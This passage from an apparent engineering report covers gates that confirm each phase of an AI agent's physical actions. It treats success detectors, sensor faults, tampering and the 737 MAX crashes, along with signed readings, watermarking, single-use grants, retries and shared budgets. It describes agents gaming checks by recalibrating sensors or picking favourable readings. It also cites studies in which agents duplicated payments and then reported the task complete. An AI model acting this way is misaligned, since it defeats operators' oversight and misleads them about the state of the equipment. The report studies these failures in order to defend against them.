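Suppose the thermometer's signal disappears after the first burst of steam. If the gate counted this as success, a broken sensor would trigger another release, and anyone could bypass the gate by cutting a cable. Such a release would be a silent failure as Or defines it.

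Counting the missing reading as failure can lead to a harmful response, even though it seems cautious. The agent may conclude that the steam never arrived and repeat the burst, or an operator may conclude that the tank has overheated and cool it unnecessarily. Schrock bans blind resending and requires the executor to look up the status of the original operation. Counting missing readings as failures would also distort the record of how often the agent's predictions are wrong.

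The gate should keep the tank in its hold while it waits for a delayed reading, consults another thermometer or asks someone to look.

### Learned success detectors

Many robot tasks have no equivalent of the tank's thermometer. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that physical interaction often lacks an independent, fully observable signal of success. Researchers increasingly give images of the attempt to a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text, and ask it whether the robot completed the task.

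A robot's joint data can be much worse than a camera image for detecting failure. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, simulated two tasks and kept 500 attempts at each that a simple check of the robot's joint data had marked as successful. But 48% of these cube transfers and 32% of these peg insertions had failed. These rates are high partly because the simulation deliberately disturbed the objects. A detector trained on joint data caught 65% of the failed insertions, and one trained on the final camera image caught 94%. The 65% is optimistic because the simulated joint sensors had no noise. The camera detector was simple, using only the object's position and size in the image, but it had been trained for that one task.

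General-purpose detectors make more mistakes. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector judges correctly, so guessing scores 50%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77%. No model exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that depend on precise contact, such as inserting a peg.

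An informal reading of one model's reasoning suggested that it was biased towards judging attempts successful when the images were ambiguous. In one case, one camera view made the grapes appear to be in the gripper, but two others clearly showed them on the table, and the model still judged the attempt successful.

Using more detectors or closer images helped only a little. A majority vote of the three best models scored 78%, compared with 76% for the best one alone. The models mostly failed on different attempts, but their errors overlapped more than independent errors would. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have scored roughly 83%. Cropping the images to the decisive area raised Gemini's score by 2.3 percentage points, correcting 223 judgments but making 160 correct ones wrong.

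Newer models have similar difficulties. Chen trained a detector called RoboJev and compared it with general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table shows balanced accuracy on 268 attempts by a type of robot arm in RoboJev's robot training data, and on 459 attempts from laboratories and robot setups absent from that data.

| Detector | Familiar robot type | Other laboratories and setups |
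|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

The general models received only four images of each attempt, while RoboJev received ten and sometimes extra camera views, so the table is not a fair ranking. The drop in scores between the columns is more informative. The general models had no special training on the first robot, yet theirs fell about as much as RoboJev's, so the second set of videos was probably harder to judge. Good results at one workstation are weak evidence of how a model will perform at another.

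Published accuracy can also mislead. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) reported in *Guardian* that their specialised detector judged 77% to 86% of robot actions correctly on three real-world test sets. Navasardyan and colleagues tested it on a wider range of sources and measured its balanced accuracy at only 63%. Another detector, RoboFAC, had a published accuracy of about 81% on a test set in which 80% of the attempts were failures. On a balanced set, it identified all 30 failures but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

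### When a detector can confirm a step

Suppose 100 of 1,000 first moves fail, and a detector correctly classifies 78% of both successes and failures. A gate relying on it would allow the next step after 22 of the 100 failures and block it after 198 of the 900 successes. If the detector were right only 60% of the time, as on contact-rich assembly, the gate would allow the next step after 40 of the 100 failures. The thermometer check misses a stuck valve less than once in a thousand times when nothing else warms the tank. A general detector should therefore not be the only confirmation for a step that could injure someone or damage equipment.

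The detector can still be useful as a veto. A physical sensor has to confirm the step, and the detector may stop the next phase but can't release it. Missing a failure then does no additional harm, although false alarms cause more holds.

A detector alone may confirm a step if the outcome is a clearly visible movement, such as a box moving from one shelf to another, and if the next phase would be tolerable even if the detector was wrong. A connector that has to click into place needs a measurement of depth or electrical contact instead. Force data may help, but in Bedi's simulations, adding them to the joint data made no measurable difference.

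The designers must also test the detector on failures of the same robot at the same workstation, and count missed failures separately from false alarms. They can't reuse a confidence threshold set on another robot or workstation, because the average gap between RoboJev's predicted probabilities and the actual success rates grew from about 3 percentage points on the familiar robot type to 15 in the other setups. Chen warns that neither a low average error nor high confidence makes such a detector a safety monitor.

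The detector should also be able to output "unclear", which the gate would treat as indeterminate. A person labelled 200 videos from public robot datasets for Chen's tests and found 65 too ambiguous to count as either success or failure.

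## Protecting the observation from faults and tampering

Even with a careful confirmation specification, the gate will release the wrong phase if the thermometer's reading is false. The gate receives the tank's temperature only through a sensor, a cable and several pieces of software, and an error can enter at any point. The table lists typical causes.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Drift | An ageing thermometer reads slightly lower each month, so the tank is hotter than the gate's figures suggest. |
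| Occlusion | The robot's own arm blocks the camera, so the picture doesn't show that the box has slipped. |
| Stale data | A network fault delivers the reading from an earlier, successful burst of steam. |
| Shared power supply | A dip in voltage shifts two thermometers by the same amount, so they still agree. |
| Software fault | A program labels degrees Fahrenheit as Celsius, so a rise of 0.8 °C looks like the predicted 1.5 °C. |
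| Intruder | Someone on the plant's network replaces the readings with invented ones. |
| The commanding AI | The agent recalibrates the thermometer, moves the camera or chooses which sensor counts. |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliners crashed after automatic equipment acted repeatedly on one false reading. No AI was involved. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a fixed rule in the flight control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

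On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21° higher than the other one. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, attributes the error to faulty calibration during an earlier repair. The flight recorder shows the difference already during the takeoff roll. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. Each time they corrected this with the electric trim switches, MCAS reset and could push again five seconds later. It did so more than 20 times in under six minutes before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading from one sensor triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. All 157 people on board died.

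MCAS resembled a phased action without a gate, because each push had a maximum size but nothing limited the total or confirmed that another push was needed. Boeing first capped each push at 0.6° of stabilizer movement and later raised the cap to 2.5° for low speeds. The stabilizer could move only 4.2° in the direction MCAS pushed it, so two uncorrected pushes could reach the end of its travel. KNKT found that Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated false activations. They judged repeated activations no worse than a single one because they assumed that pilots would undo each push.

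The Lion Air first officer tried to check the aircraft's altitude independently by asking air traffic control, but the controller's display showed the figure the aircraft was transmitting. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to display a warning when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of a software error the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. KNKT lists nine contributing factors, including maintenance records and crew coordination, so the reliance on one sensor was not the only cause. The previous day's crew encountered the same fault and landed safely after switching off the electric trim.

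According to *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US Federal Aviation Administration, 2020), the redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5°. It can act only once each time the angle becomes high, and it stops before the stabilizer reaches a position the pilots couldn't counteract with the control column. The limits on repetition and total movement would keep the aircraft controllable even if both sensors were wrong.

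A gate that measures only changes can miss a constant error like the one on the Lion Air flight. A thermometer that always reads 10 °C too low still measures a rise of 1.5 °C correctly, but the tank is 10 °C closer to its limit than the reading indicates. The gate therefore needs to check the temperature itself as well as the rise.

### Why a second sensor helps less than expected

Suppose each of two sensors misses a fault 1% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it only 0.01% of the time. But some misses have a shared cause, such as a bad batch of parts. If *p* is the chance that one sensor misses the fault and *β* is the share of misses with a common cause, the chance that both miss it is

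$$P = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

With *p* = 1% and *β* = 10%, this gives 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent sensors. A third sensor of the same kind would only reduce it to about 0.10%, because the shared cause affects all three. Halving *β* would reduce it to about 0.06%, so making the two sensors more different usually helps more than adding a third of the same kind.

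Engineers call this the beta-factor model. The international standard IEC 61508 gives a *β* of 1% to 10% for field equipment, according to *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, a page by the safety consultancy exida. Experience suggests this may be too optimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. For process transmitters, which measure level, pressure, temperature and flow, it suggested 15%, compared with 6% in a 2013 industry handbook. Of 112 dangerous failures in these transmitters that automatic checks had missed, 32 belonged to events with a shared cause.

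A *β* of 15% would raise the joint miss rate in the example to about 0.16%. Hauge and colleagues found large differences between installations, so the figure is only a guide for any particular plant. It also comes from ordinary faults, not tampering. If an AI agent or an intruder can change both sensors with one password, nearly all the misses caused by tampering will be shared by both sensors.

Sensors with a shared fault can outvote a correct one. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed off the French coast, killing all seven people on board, after the crew lost control while testing the stall protection during a check flight. *Information Sheet I*, from France's accident investigator, the BEA, states that two angle-of-attack sensors had stopped moving in level flight. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the sensors had not been properly shielded when the aircraft was rinsed to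 remove dust. Water entered at least two of the three and later froze. Two sensors stuck at similar angles agree, so a majority vote would reject the third, even if it was the only one still working.

Using sensors that work on different physical principles reduces this risk. For the tank, the gate could combine a thermometer with a meter for the condensed steam that leaves the heating coil. For a robot lifting a box, it could combine a scale under the table with a camera. This helps detect faults that affect one type of sensor, such as ice, fog or a bad batch of thermometers. It does not help if both signals pass through the same faulty converter, or if the gate's records assign both sensors to the wrong tank. At BC Hydro, one wiring error gave three devices false information because they all used the same circuit. Each sensor therefore needs its own power supply and its own path to the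 gate. Separate ownership is not sufficient either. Schrock's format requires an observer outside the executor's control, but Schrock warns that such sources may still be correlated or colluding.

Requiring two confirmations also stops more correct actions than requiring one. If each sensor wrongly rejects 1% of correct actions and shares a tenth of those errors with the other sensor, the gate will stop about 1.9% of correct actions.

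### Limiting the agent's control over sensors

An agent that can choose which readings count can pass the check without falsifying anything. Suppose the steam valve is stuck and the tank stays cold. With thermometer noise of 0.5 °C, a single reading has about a 7% chance of exceeding the 0.75 °C needed to pass. If the agent can submit the highest of 20 readings, the chance rises to about 75%. The specification must therefore fix the sensor, the time and the number of readings before the action starts, and the gate must collect the readings itself.

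The agent's account should also lack permission to change calibration, measuring range or sampling rate. Software enforces these permissions and may contain mistakes, so hardware can provide stronger protection. *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) uses a switch that works only once after each restart. Trusted software configures the sensor, then transfers control of it to a fixed circuit. From then on, other software can request measurements but can't read the sensor directly or change its settings. A restart returns control to the trusted software, so the agent must not be able to replace that software.

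Physical access is harder to restrict. A camera on the robot's arm shows only what the robot points it at, so the camera the gate relies on should be on a wall, out of the arm's reach. An agent that controls a heater near the thermometer could warm the thermometer instead of the tank, perhaps accidentally while heating a neighbouring pipe. Designers therefore need to list all equipment that can affect the reading, and the gate should block the agent's commands to that equipment until the measurement is complete.

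### Signed and fresh readings

A sensor can protect its messages by attaching a code calculated from the reading and a secret key. The gate checks the code and rejects any reading that someone has altered or invented. An intruder could still record a genuine message and send it again, so each message also needs a number that never repeats.

Noori and Shepherd built both protections into a prototype with a small accelerometer. A dedicated circuit encrypts each sample and adds the code before any ordinary software can handle it. At the receiving end, a special processor instruction releases the sample only if the code is valid and the sequence number is higher than the last one. A value that changes at every restart blocks messages from before the restart. The process takes 51.9 microseconds, which is fast enough for almost any gate. The test system's estimated power consumption rose from 118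 to 368 milliwatts, which could be a problem for a battery-powered sensor.

Sequence numbers show the order of readings but not their age. An intruder could hold back a message for an hour and then deliver it as the newest. To prevent this, the gate can send an unpredictable number with each request and start a timer. The sensor must take a new measurement and include the number in its signed reply. If the reply arrives within two seconds, the reading is at most two seconds old.

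These methods detect changes that occur after the measurement, but a thermometer stuck at the wrong temperature can still sign its readings. Noori and Shepherd explicitly exclude physical attacks on the sensor and manipulation of the quantity it measures. An intruder can also block the messages, in which case the gate keeps the tank in its hold.

### Checking the sensor's software

Many sensors contain a small computer, and altered software on it could sign false readings with the correct key. Attestation helps detect this. A protected part of the device calculates and signs a digest of the installed software, and the gate compares it with the digest of the approved version. A system by Liu and colleagues, included in Noori and Shepherd's survey, also covers the sensor's configuration, so the gate could detect changed settings.

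A reading may pass through several programs before it reaches the gate. *Cerisier* (2026) presents a method for proving what attestation guarantees in such a chain. In its example, one program reads a sensor and another processes the result. The main program can establish that the value it receives is a genuine, processed sensor reading, even though an adversary set up the first program.

Attestation doesn't detect worn parts, a loose thermometer or mistakes in the approved software, such as confusing Fahrenheit with Celsius. The software might also change after the check but before the measurement. Noori and Shepherd describe one response, a system called APEX for small processors, which has the device prove that the intended program produced a particular output.

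### Checks against physical laws and other readings

Physical laws limit which combinations of readings are possible. Warming 1,000 kg of water by 1.5 °C takes about 6,300 kilojoules, and each kilogram of steam gives up about 2,260 kilojoules as it condenses. The coil therefore needs about 2.8 kg of steam, ignoring losses. If the steam meter shows only 0.3 kg, one of the instruments is wrong or something else is heating the tank. On the Lion Air flight, the stall warning conflicted with the cockpit instruments, which showed a fairly level aircraft moving fast.

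Such checks can detect when a working sensor is measuring the wrong thing, but they are only as precise as the physical model. If nobody knows how full the tank is, the same rise could come from 0.9 kg of steam in a tank that is a third full. An intruder who understands the plant could also invent readings consistent with the physics.

Satellite navigation uses a related method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver needs signals from four satellites to calculate its position and correct its clock. A fifth signal provides a check, because all five should fit a single position to within normal noise. If they don't, at least one is wrong. With six signals, the receiver can identify a single faulty one by leaving out each in turn until the other five agree.

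The gate can do the same with three thermometers in the tank. If *y*ᵢ are the measured rises, *ȳ* is their mean and *σ* is the noise of each measurement, the test calculates

$$S = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{3}(y_i-\bar{y})^2$$

When all three thermometers work, *S* exceeds 13.8 only 0.1% of the time. Suppose *σ* is 0.5 °C and the thermometers show rises of 1.4, 1.6 and 4.5 °C. Then *S* is about 24, so the gate blocks the next phase. The first two thermometers agree, so the third is probably faulty.

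With single readings, the test usually misses an error of up to about 2.3 °C in one thermometer, even though the predicted rise is only 1.5 °C. Averaging five readings from each thermometer lowers this limit to about 1 °C. The method also normally assumes that only one source is faulty. It fails if two thermometers share the same error, or if somebody transmits a complete set of false satellite signals that agree with one another.

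### Physical watermarking

The earlier tests use whatever readings the action produces. Physical watermarking adds a small, secret, random signal to the command and looks for its effect in the measurements. For example, the gate might vary the steam flow slightly in a pattern the agent can't predict. If the thermometer measures this tank, its readings will contain the same pattern, delayed and smoothed. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) describes a general procedure for tracing such signals through a control system to detect malicious sensors. The second pulse of steam described earlier, sent at a time the agent doesn't know, is a simple form of watermarking.

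The method is particularly good at detecting replayed recordings because, as *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) explains, old readings don't match the response expected from the new watermark. An intruder who had to guess a pattern of ten on-or-off pulses would succeed about once in 1,024 attempts. The method also detects a thermometer that is disconnected or in the wrong tank.

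A weak watermark takes a long time to detect. The formula that gave five readings for the tank's first move gives about 955 for a watermark that raises or lowers the temperature by 0.1 °C. At one reading every 10 seconds, the test would take more than two and a half hours. With a fast motor's sensor taking 100 readings a second, it would take about ten seconds. Watermarking therefore suits drones and motors better than slow tanks. A stronger watermark is quicker to detect but disturbs the equipment more, and its effect must stay within the envelope.

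Ordinary disturbances can look like tampering. Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues developed tests that can tell sensor attacks from the effect of wind in *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017), and demonstrated them on simulated autonomous vehicles. Their proofs cover attacks that follow a specified model, on systems whose response is linear and does not change over time. The simple pattern test for the tank would also miss a constant error, because a thermometer that always reads 10 °C too low still follows the pattern.

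The watermark must stay secret from the agent. If the agent could see the varied valve command, it could calculate the expected response and add it to false readings. The gate, however, needs a record of the exact signal that reached the valve. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) notes that this kind of defence requires access to a robot's internal control signals. The gate should therefore add the watermark itself, after the agent issues its command and just before the signal reaches the actuator.

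### External sensors around robots

The load a robot carries can block its onboard cameras, which usually share the robot's power supply. Fixed cameras around the workplace avoid both problems. The chipmaker NVIDIA calls onboard sensing "inside-out" safety and external sensing "outside-in" safety (*Robotics Safety*). It launched a package called Halos for Robotics on 22 June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (2026). The package includes the Outside-In Safety Blueprint, an open-source design for using external cameras. The following account is NVIDIA's own and gives no error rates.

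As NVIDIA describes the design, AI software tracks people and vehicles across several cameras and reports events, such as a worker entering a marked zone. A separate monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and scenes unlike the training data. Another component combines events from different cameras and discards any that arrive too late. An isolated part of the computer, with its own power and clock, makes the final decision and can slow or stop the robot.

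NVIDIA's main example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's sensors may mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles and make it slow to a crawl or stop. When the external cameras show that the forklift is inside and the loading area is empty, NVIDIA's system mutes the forklift's onboard safety system. It switches the onboard safety system back on when a worker enters or a camera's view deteriorates. The testing company TÜV Rheinland inspected this example as a safety concept.

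Muting the onboard system removes much of the benefit of having two sets of sensors. If the cameras and the onboard system each miss a worker 1% of the time, and a tenth of the misses share a cause, both miss the worker about 0.11% of the time. With only the cameras, the miss rate is 1%. Adding cameras may not help much, because the same AI software interprets all the images and may fail to recognize the same person in several views.

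Discarding a late message is safe if it reports that the area is clear, but discarding one that reports someone entering could leave the forklift's protection off. The system must therefore restore the protection whenever it has no recent messages. NVIDIA's monitor treats a lost connection as a reason to do so.

A gate could use the cameras without any muting. They already track each vehicle's position and speed, so they could check whether a forklift's first metre of travel matched the prediction. The forklift's onboard safety system would stay on throughout as a separate safety function.

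## Releasing, holding and withdrawing permission

Once the gate has a reliable reading, it must determine whether the equipment may continue. It also needs a safe response for when a reading, a reply or a decision never arrives. Engineers can specify this behaviour as a state machine, which lists the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The table gives an example for the heated tank.

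| State | What happens | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The gate checks the prediction, the envelope and the planned hold. Nothing moves. | The proposal lapses. |
| First move permitted | The valve controller has a grant but has not used it. | The grant expires. The gate moves to "held" until it knows whether the controller used the grant. |
| Acting | The steam valve is open within its envelope. | The controller closes the valve by its own clock. |
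| Observing | The valve is closed while the temperature settles and the gate takes readings. | The result is indeterminate, so the gate moves to "held". |
| Confirmed | The gate calculates the next envelope, or ends the action if it is complete. | The reading is now too old, so the gate measures again. |
| Next phase permitted | The controller has a new grant for a new envelope. | As for the first move. |
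| Held | The valve stays closed while people or other sensors supply the missing evidence. | The equipment goes to its exit state and the gate withdraws permission. |
| Withdrawn | The gate issues no more grants for this proposal. | There is no time limit. The agent has to submit a new proposal. |

None of these timeouts releases another phase. The valve also closes at the end of every phase, so the gate never has to send a command to block the next one. If the gate loses power during an observation, the tank is already in its hold.

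In pseudocode, the sequence is:

```
check the proposal; record its prediction, hold and exit
envelope = first move

REPEAT:
    reserve the worst-case effect in the shared budget
        budget too small               -> HELD
    issue a grant: one device, one envelope, one use, 5 seconds
    wait for the device's report
        unused at expiry, or no report -> HELD
    read the sensors between the earliest and latest times
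        wrong, missing or late         -> HELD
    charge the measured effect to the budget
    if the action is complete: stop
    envelope = next size, calculated from the reading

HELD:
    valid evidence shows the right effect   -> next phase
    proof that the command never ran        -> new grant, same phase
    wrong effect, or hold time has run out  -> exit, then WITHDRAWN
```

### Grants that work only once

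A permission requirement is effective only if the last component before the physical device, such as a valve, blocks any command that lacks permission. *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) therefore has one component decide whether to issue permission and another independently verify it just before the action takes effect.

In Das's draft on industrial commands, the grant for 8.0 bar described earlier is also valid for only one operating mode. The last-moment check can therefore block the command if a technician locked the equipment for maintenance while the command was queued.

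This protection fails if the agent can reach the same valve another way. In one of Das's examples, the supervised route requires a grant, but the hardware also accepts raw Modbus commands from the network. Das requires engineers to close such a route or list it as an exception. Listing is reasonable for a hardwired operator panel, but for phased authorization, engineers have to close every route the agent could use.

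Single use can also fail where the grants are issued. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with permission to transfer $500 once. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement never arrives, so the agent requests permission again. An issuer that has tracked only the first token may create a second one, allowing the agent to repeat the transfer even though each token is used only once. The remedy is to keep a permanent record of the approval itself, so that a repeated request returns the existing grant. A gate can file each grant under its proposal and phase number. It should convert units before doing so, or an agent might get separate grants for 1.5 bar and 150 kPa, the same pressure.

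Das's pseudocode marks the grant as used and drives the output in one indivisible step. A database can update two entries this way, but a controller can't update a database entry and drive a motor this way, because the power can fail between the two actions. The controller should record the use before driving the output. After a power failure, the gate may be unable to determine whether the valve moved, but the valve can't move again under the same grant.

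Conditions may also change before a grant expires. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) numbers each version of an agent's authority. In one example, an agent gets approval for a trade under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42, so the system refuses the queued order. Shajari tested the method only on simulated trading. For the tank, a failed level gauge could create a new version, since the envelope may have relied on knowing how full the tank was.

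### Select-before-operate

Power companies already use a two-step form of permission for equipment such as circuit breakers. In DNP3, one of their main control protocols, a control room can first send a "select" command for a particular output. The equipment arms that output but activates it only when a matching "operate" command arrives, according to Rockwell Automation's *DNP3 Application Layer function codes*. If the second command doesn't arrive within a time limit, the controller cancels the selection. The default limit is 10 seconds in Rockwell Automation's *Application Layer settings*.

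Select-before-operate helps catch garbled messages and wrong addresses. Selecting a breaker has no physical effect, so it provides no evidence that the breaker works and doesn't count as a first move. DNP3's operate commands don't check the result either. According to Inductive Automation's *system.dnp3*, the success code means only that the equipment accepted, initiated or queued the request. The control room has to read the breaker's position separately.

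Selection is optional in IEC 61850, a newer family of standards for substations. Schneider Electric's *Control Models* lists variants with and without it, each with "normal" or "enhanced" security. Under enhanced security, the equipment also monitors the resulting status and ends the sequence with a message saying whether the operation succeeded.

| Variant | Requires selection first? | Checks the resulting position? |
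|---|---|---|
| DNP3 direct operate | No | No |
| DNP3 select, then operate | Yes | No |
| IEC 61850 direct, normal security | No | No |
| IEC 61850 select-before-operate, normal security | Yes | No |
| IEC 61850 direct, enhanced security | No | Yes |
| IEC 61850 select-before-operate, enhanced security | Yes | Yes |

NettedAutomation's *What is "Control with Enhanced Security"?* (2015) suggests "Control with Confirmed Feedback" as a better name. The "security" in the original name does not refer to protection against intruders. To show what the final message adds, the paper gives the example of a spring-driven breaker whose spring needs time to recharge after the breaker trips. The breaker reports its open position at once but sends the final message only when the spring is ready. A gate needs to make the same distinction, because a phase can have the right effect and still leave the equipment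 unable to perform the next phase or to retreat from it.

The enhanced variants still check only the position of the switch. A breaker may be closed while the line beyond it is dead, so a gate would also need to measure voltage or current.

### Choosing the hold and the exit

Closing the steam valve is a safe hold for the tank, but stopping other equipment can cause an accident. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) makes this point about industrial robots in *Physical AI Safety* and advises companies to approve exit states in advance. In the illustrative table below, a hold keeps the equipment safe while the action might still continue, and an exit ends the action.

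| Equipment | Why a plain stop is unsafe | Hold | What limits the hold | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne drone | It falls if the motors stop. | Hover | Battery and wind | Land at a chosen site |
| Robot with a lifted load | A gripper may drop the load if it loses power. | Brakes on, grip maintained | Strength of the grip | Lower the load onto a clear surface |
| Reacting batch | Heat builds up if the stirrer and cooling stop. | Stop the feed, keep stirring and cooling | Cooling supply and unreacted material | Cool the batch or add an agent that stops the reaction |

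Before each phase, the gate should check that the hold can last long enough for the observation and any decision after it:

$$T_{\text{hold}} \ge T_{\text{observe}} + T_{\text{decide}}$$

Suppose a drone has 12 minutes of battery left and needs 4 minutes to land, including a reserve, so it can hover for 8 minutes. If the measurement takes 1 minute and a human decision may take 10, the drone should not start the phase.

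Das's rule that a timeout must never cause movement works for a valve but not for a drone that has run out of hovering time. The gate should therefore permit the exit when it permits each phase, so that the drone can land even after losing contact. This permission should cover only the planned descent, or an agent could use the exit to make a flight that the gate had refused.

Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard. A robot may be working perfectly on a safe task that it is no longer authorized to do, for instance because the customer has cancelled the order. Cutting its power with an emergency stop could then create a hazard. Existing standards such as PackML (operating states for machines) and ISA-88 (batch processes) may already provide suitable ways to stop, but Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to check that they do.

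### Retries after an unknown result

If the valve controller receives a grant and then stops replying, the valve may have opened, may have stayed shut or may be about to open. Software agents already face this problem. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a Claude Sonnet 5 agent that had to pay eight coworkers $200 each. The first payment went through but returned an error. In one run, the agent checked its past payments before continuing. In another, it paid the same person again and emptied the account. Both runs met all eleven requirements of the task's own evaluation.

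Checking whether an action has taken effect before retrying it does not always prevent duplicates. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated software services. The leading models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of episodes when it had taken effect but its acknowledgement was missing. When the first request was still on its way, they found no sign of it, sent another, and caused a duplicate in 56% of episodes.

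Li proved that checking alone can't prevent this unless there is a known limit on how late the first request can act. If a request times out at *t*₀, can still take effect up to Δ later, and needs up to *λ* for that effect to become visible, then an empty reading is conclusive only after

$$t_0 + \Delta + \lambda$$

An expiring grant limits how late the steam can start. If the valve controller rejects any grant more than five seconds old, the steam can't start more than five seconds after the grant is issued. The gate then waits for the length of the burst plus ten minutes for the temperature to settle. If a working thermometer still shows no rise, that command won't warm the tank later. This reasoning depends on the controller's clock, so the agent must not be able to change the clock.

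The device can also recognize repeats. Many online services accept an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when a client repeats a request, so that they act on the request only once. In Li's tests, offering such a key for every action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. A grant's number can serve the same purpose if the valve controller permanently records the numbers it has used.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) accepts a retry only if there is proof that the first attempt ended without effect and can't act later, or if the receiving system guarantees that a repeat with the same key will have no further effect. It also found that a model's choice can depend on wording. GPT-5.6 Luna, given a valid key and an invalid one, recovered safely in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery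 key". Two related models made no mistakes, but the result is a good reason to put the retry rule in the gate and not in the agent's instructions.

Engineers can make some physical commands safer to repeat by specifying an end point. Repeating "set the valve to 10%" leaves the valve at 10%, while repeating "open the valve 10% further" opens it more each time. Repeating "run steam for 60 seconds" also adds more heat. A better command would run steam until the meter's running total reaches a stated figure, provided the meter works and nobody resets it.

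### Rollback as a new action

An agent that has overheated the tank may propose to cool it. But the cold-water valve may also be stuck or connected to the wrong tank, so the rollback needs its own prediction, first move and confirmation. The gate must also hold the rollback until the result of the heating is known, because cooling a tank that the steam never reached would create a second error. An exit does not have to wait, because its purpose is to reach a safe condition, not to restore the earlier one.

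A reversed action still counts as having happened. Li counts a duplicate payment even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice. Similarly, a vessel that is heated and then cooled to reverse the action has still gone through an extra cycle of thermal stress. In 90% of Li's episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so the gate needs to count actions itself rather than rely on the agent's reports.

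### A budget for accumulated effect

If a tank of water can tolerate 2 grams of a chemical and two agents each have permission to add up to 2 grams, both can obey their limits and together add 4 grams. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that software agents can't guarantee they will stay within a shared budget if each checks only its own use. One remedy is to check the total in a common ledger before every action. The other is to divide the budget into fixed quotas, which is simpler but prevents one agent from using another's leftover share.

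*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents at a company that could tolerate $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. Each agent could spend up to $50,000 per order, and a sudden price rise led them all to try to buy at once. With only individual limits, the agents exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a thousand agents, the factor was 48. A ledger that reserved part of the $250,000 before each purchase kept every run within the company's tolerance.

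Mohammadi also tried a circuit breaker, which stopped all purchases once the observed losses reached the limit. Losses ended 3% over the limit when they were reported to the breaker immediately, but at 2.2 times the limit when they were reported late. Physical effects often appear late, so the gate has to reserve part of the limit for an action's effect before the action begins.

For the chemical, the gate might reserve 2 grams for a planned dose of 1 gram, because a faulty pump could deliver twice as much. If the measurement then shows the dose was at most 1.2 grams, the gate returns 0.8 grams to the budget. If the measurement is missing, the whole reservation stays in place. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) applies this rule to software, where a timeout can't release a reservation.

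The budget should belong to the tank rather than to an agent or session. Otherwise, an agent could get a fresh allowance by starting again. If an agent delegates work, its own allowance should shrink by the amount it passes on. *Concordat* (2026), a software tool for agents, does this, but an early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its allowance by delegating a negative amount. A tank's heating budget recovers over several hours as the tank cools, but a budget for how much metal a robot may grind off a shaft never recovers.

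A shared budget blocks useful work when many agents need it at once. In Mohammadi's simulation, it admitted only 14% of the purchases during the price rise. It also protects only against the effects that its designers count correctly. If one power failure could make ten pumps overrun together, the gate has to reserve enough for all ten rather than treat the faults as independent.

### Fast control within a phase

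A gate can take minutes to decide without slowing down a controller that acts every few milliseconds, because the gate works only between phases. For frequent supervised commands, Das allows one full evaluation to approve a band of values for a limited time. A local component then checks each command against the band, typically in less than 5 milliseconds, and any command outside the band needs a new evaluation.

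A phase can work in the same way. The warehouse robot's first move of 0.3 metres at 0.4 m/s lasts 0.75 seconds. If its AI model sends 20 commands a second, one grant of permission has to cover 15 commands. A limiter next to the motors enforces limits on speed and total distance, and the robot can steer freely within them.

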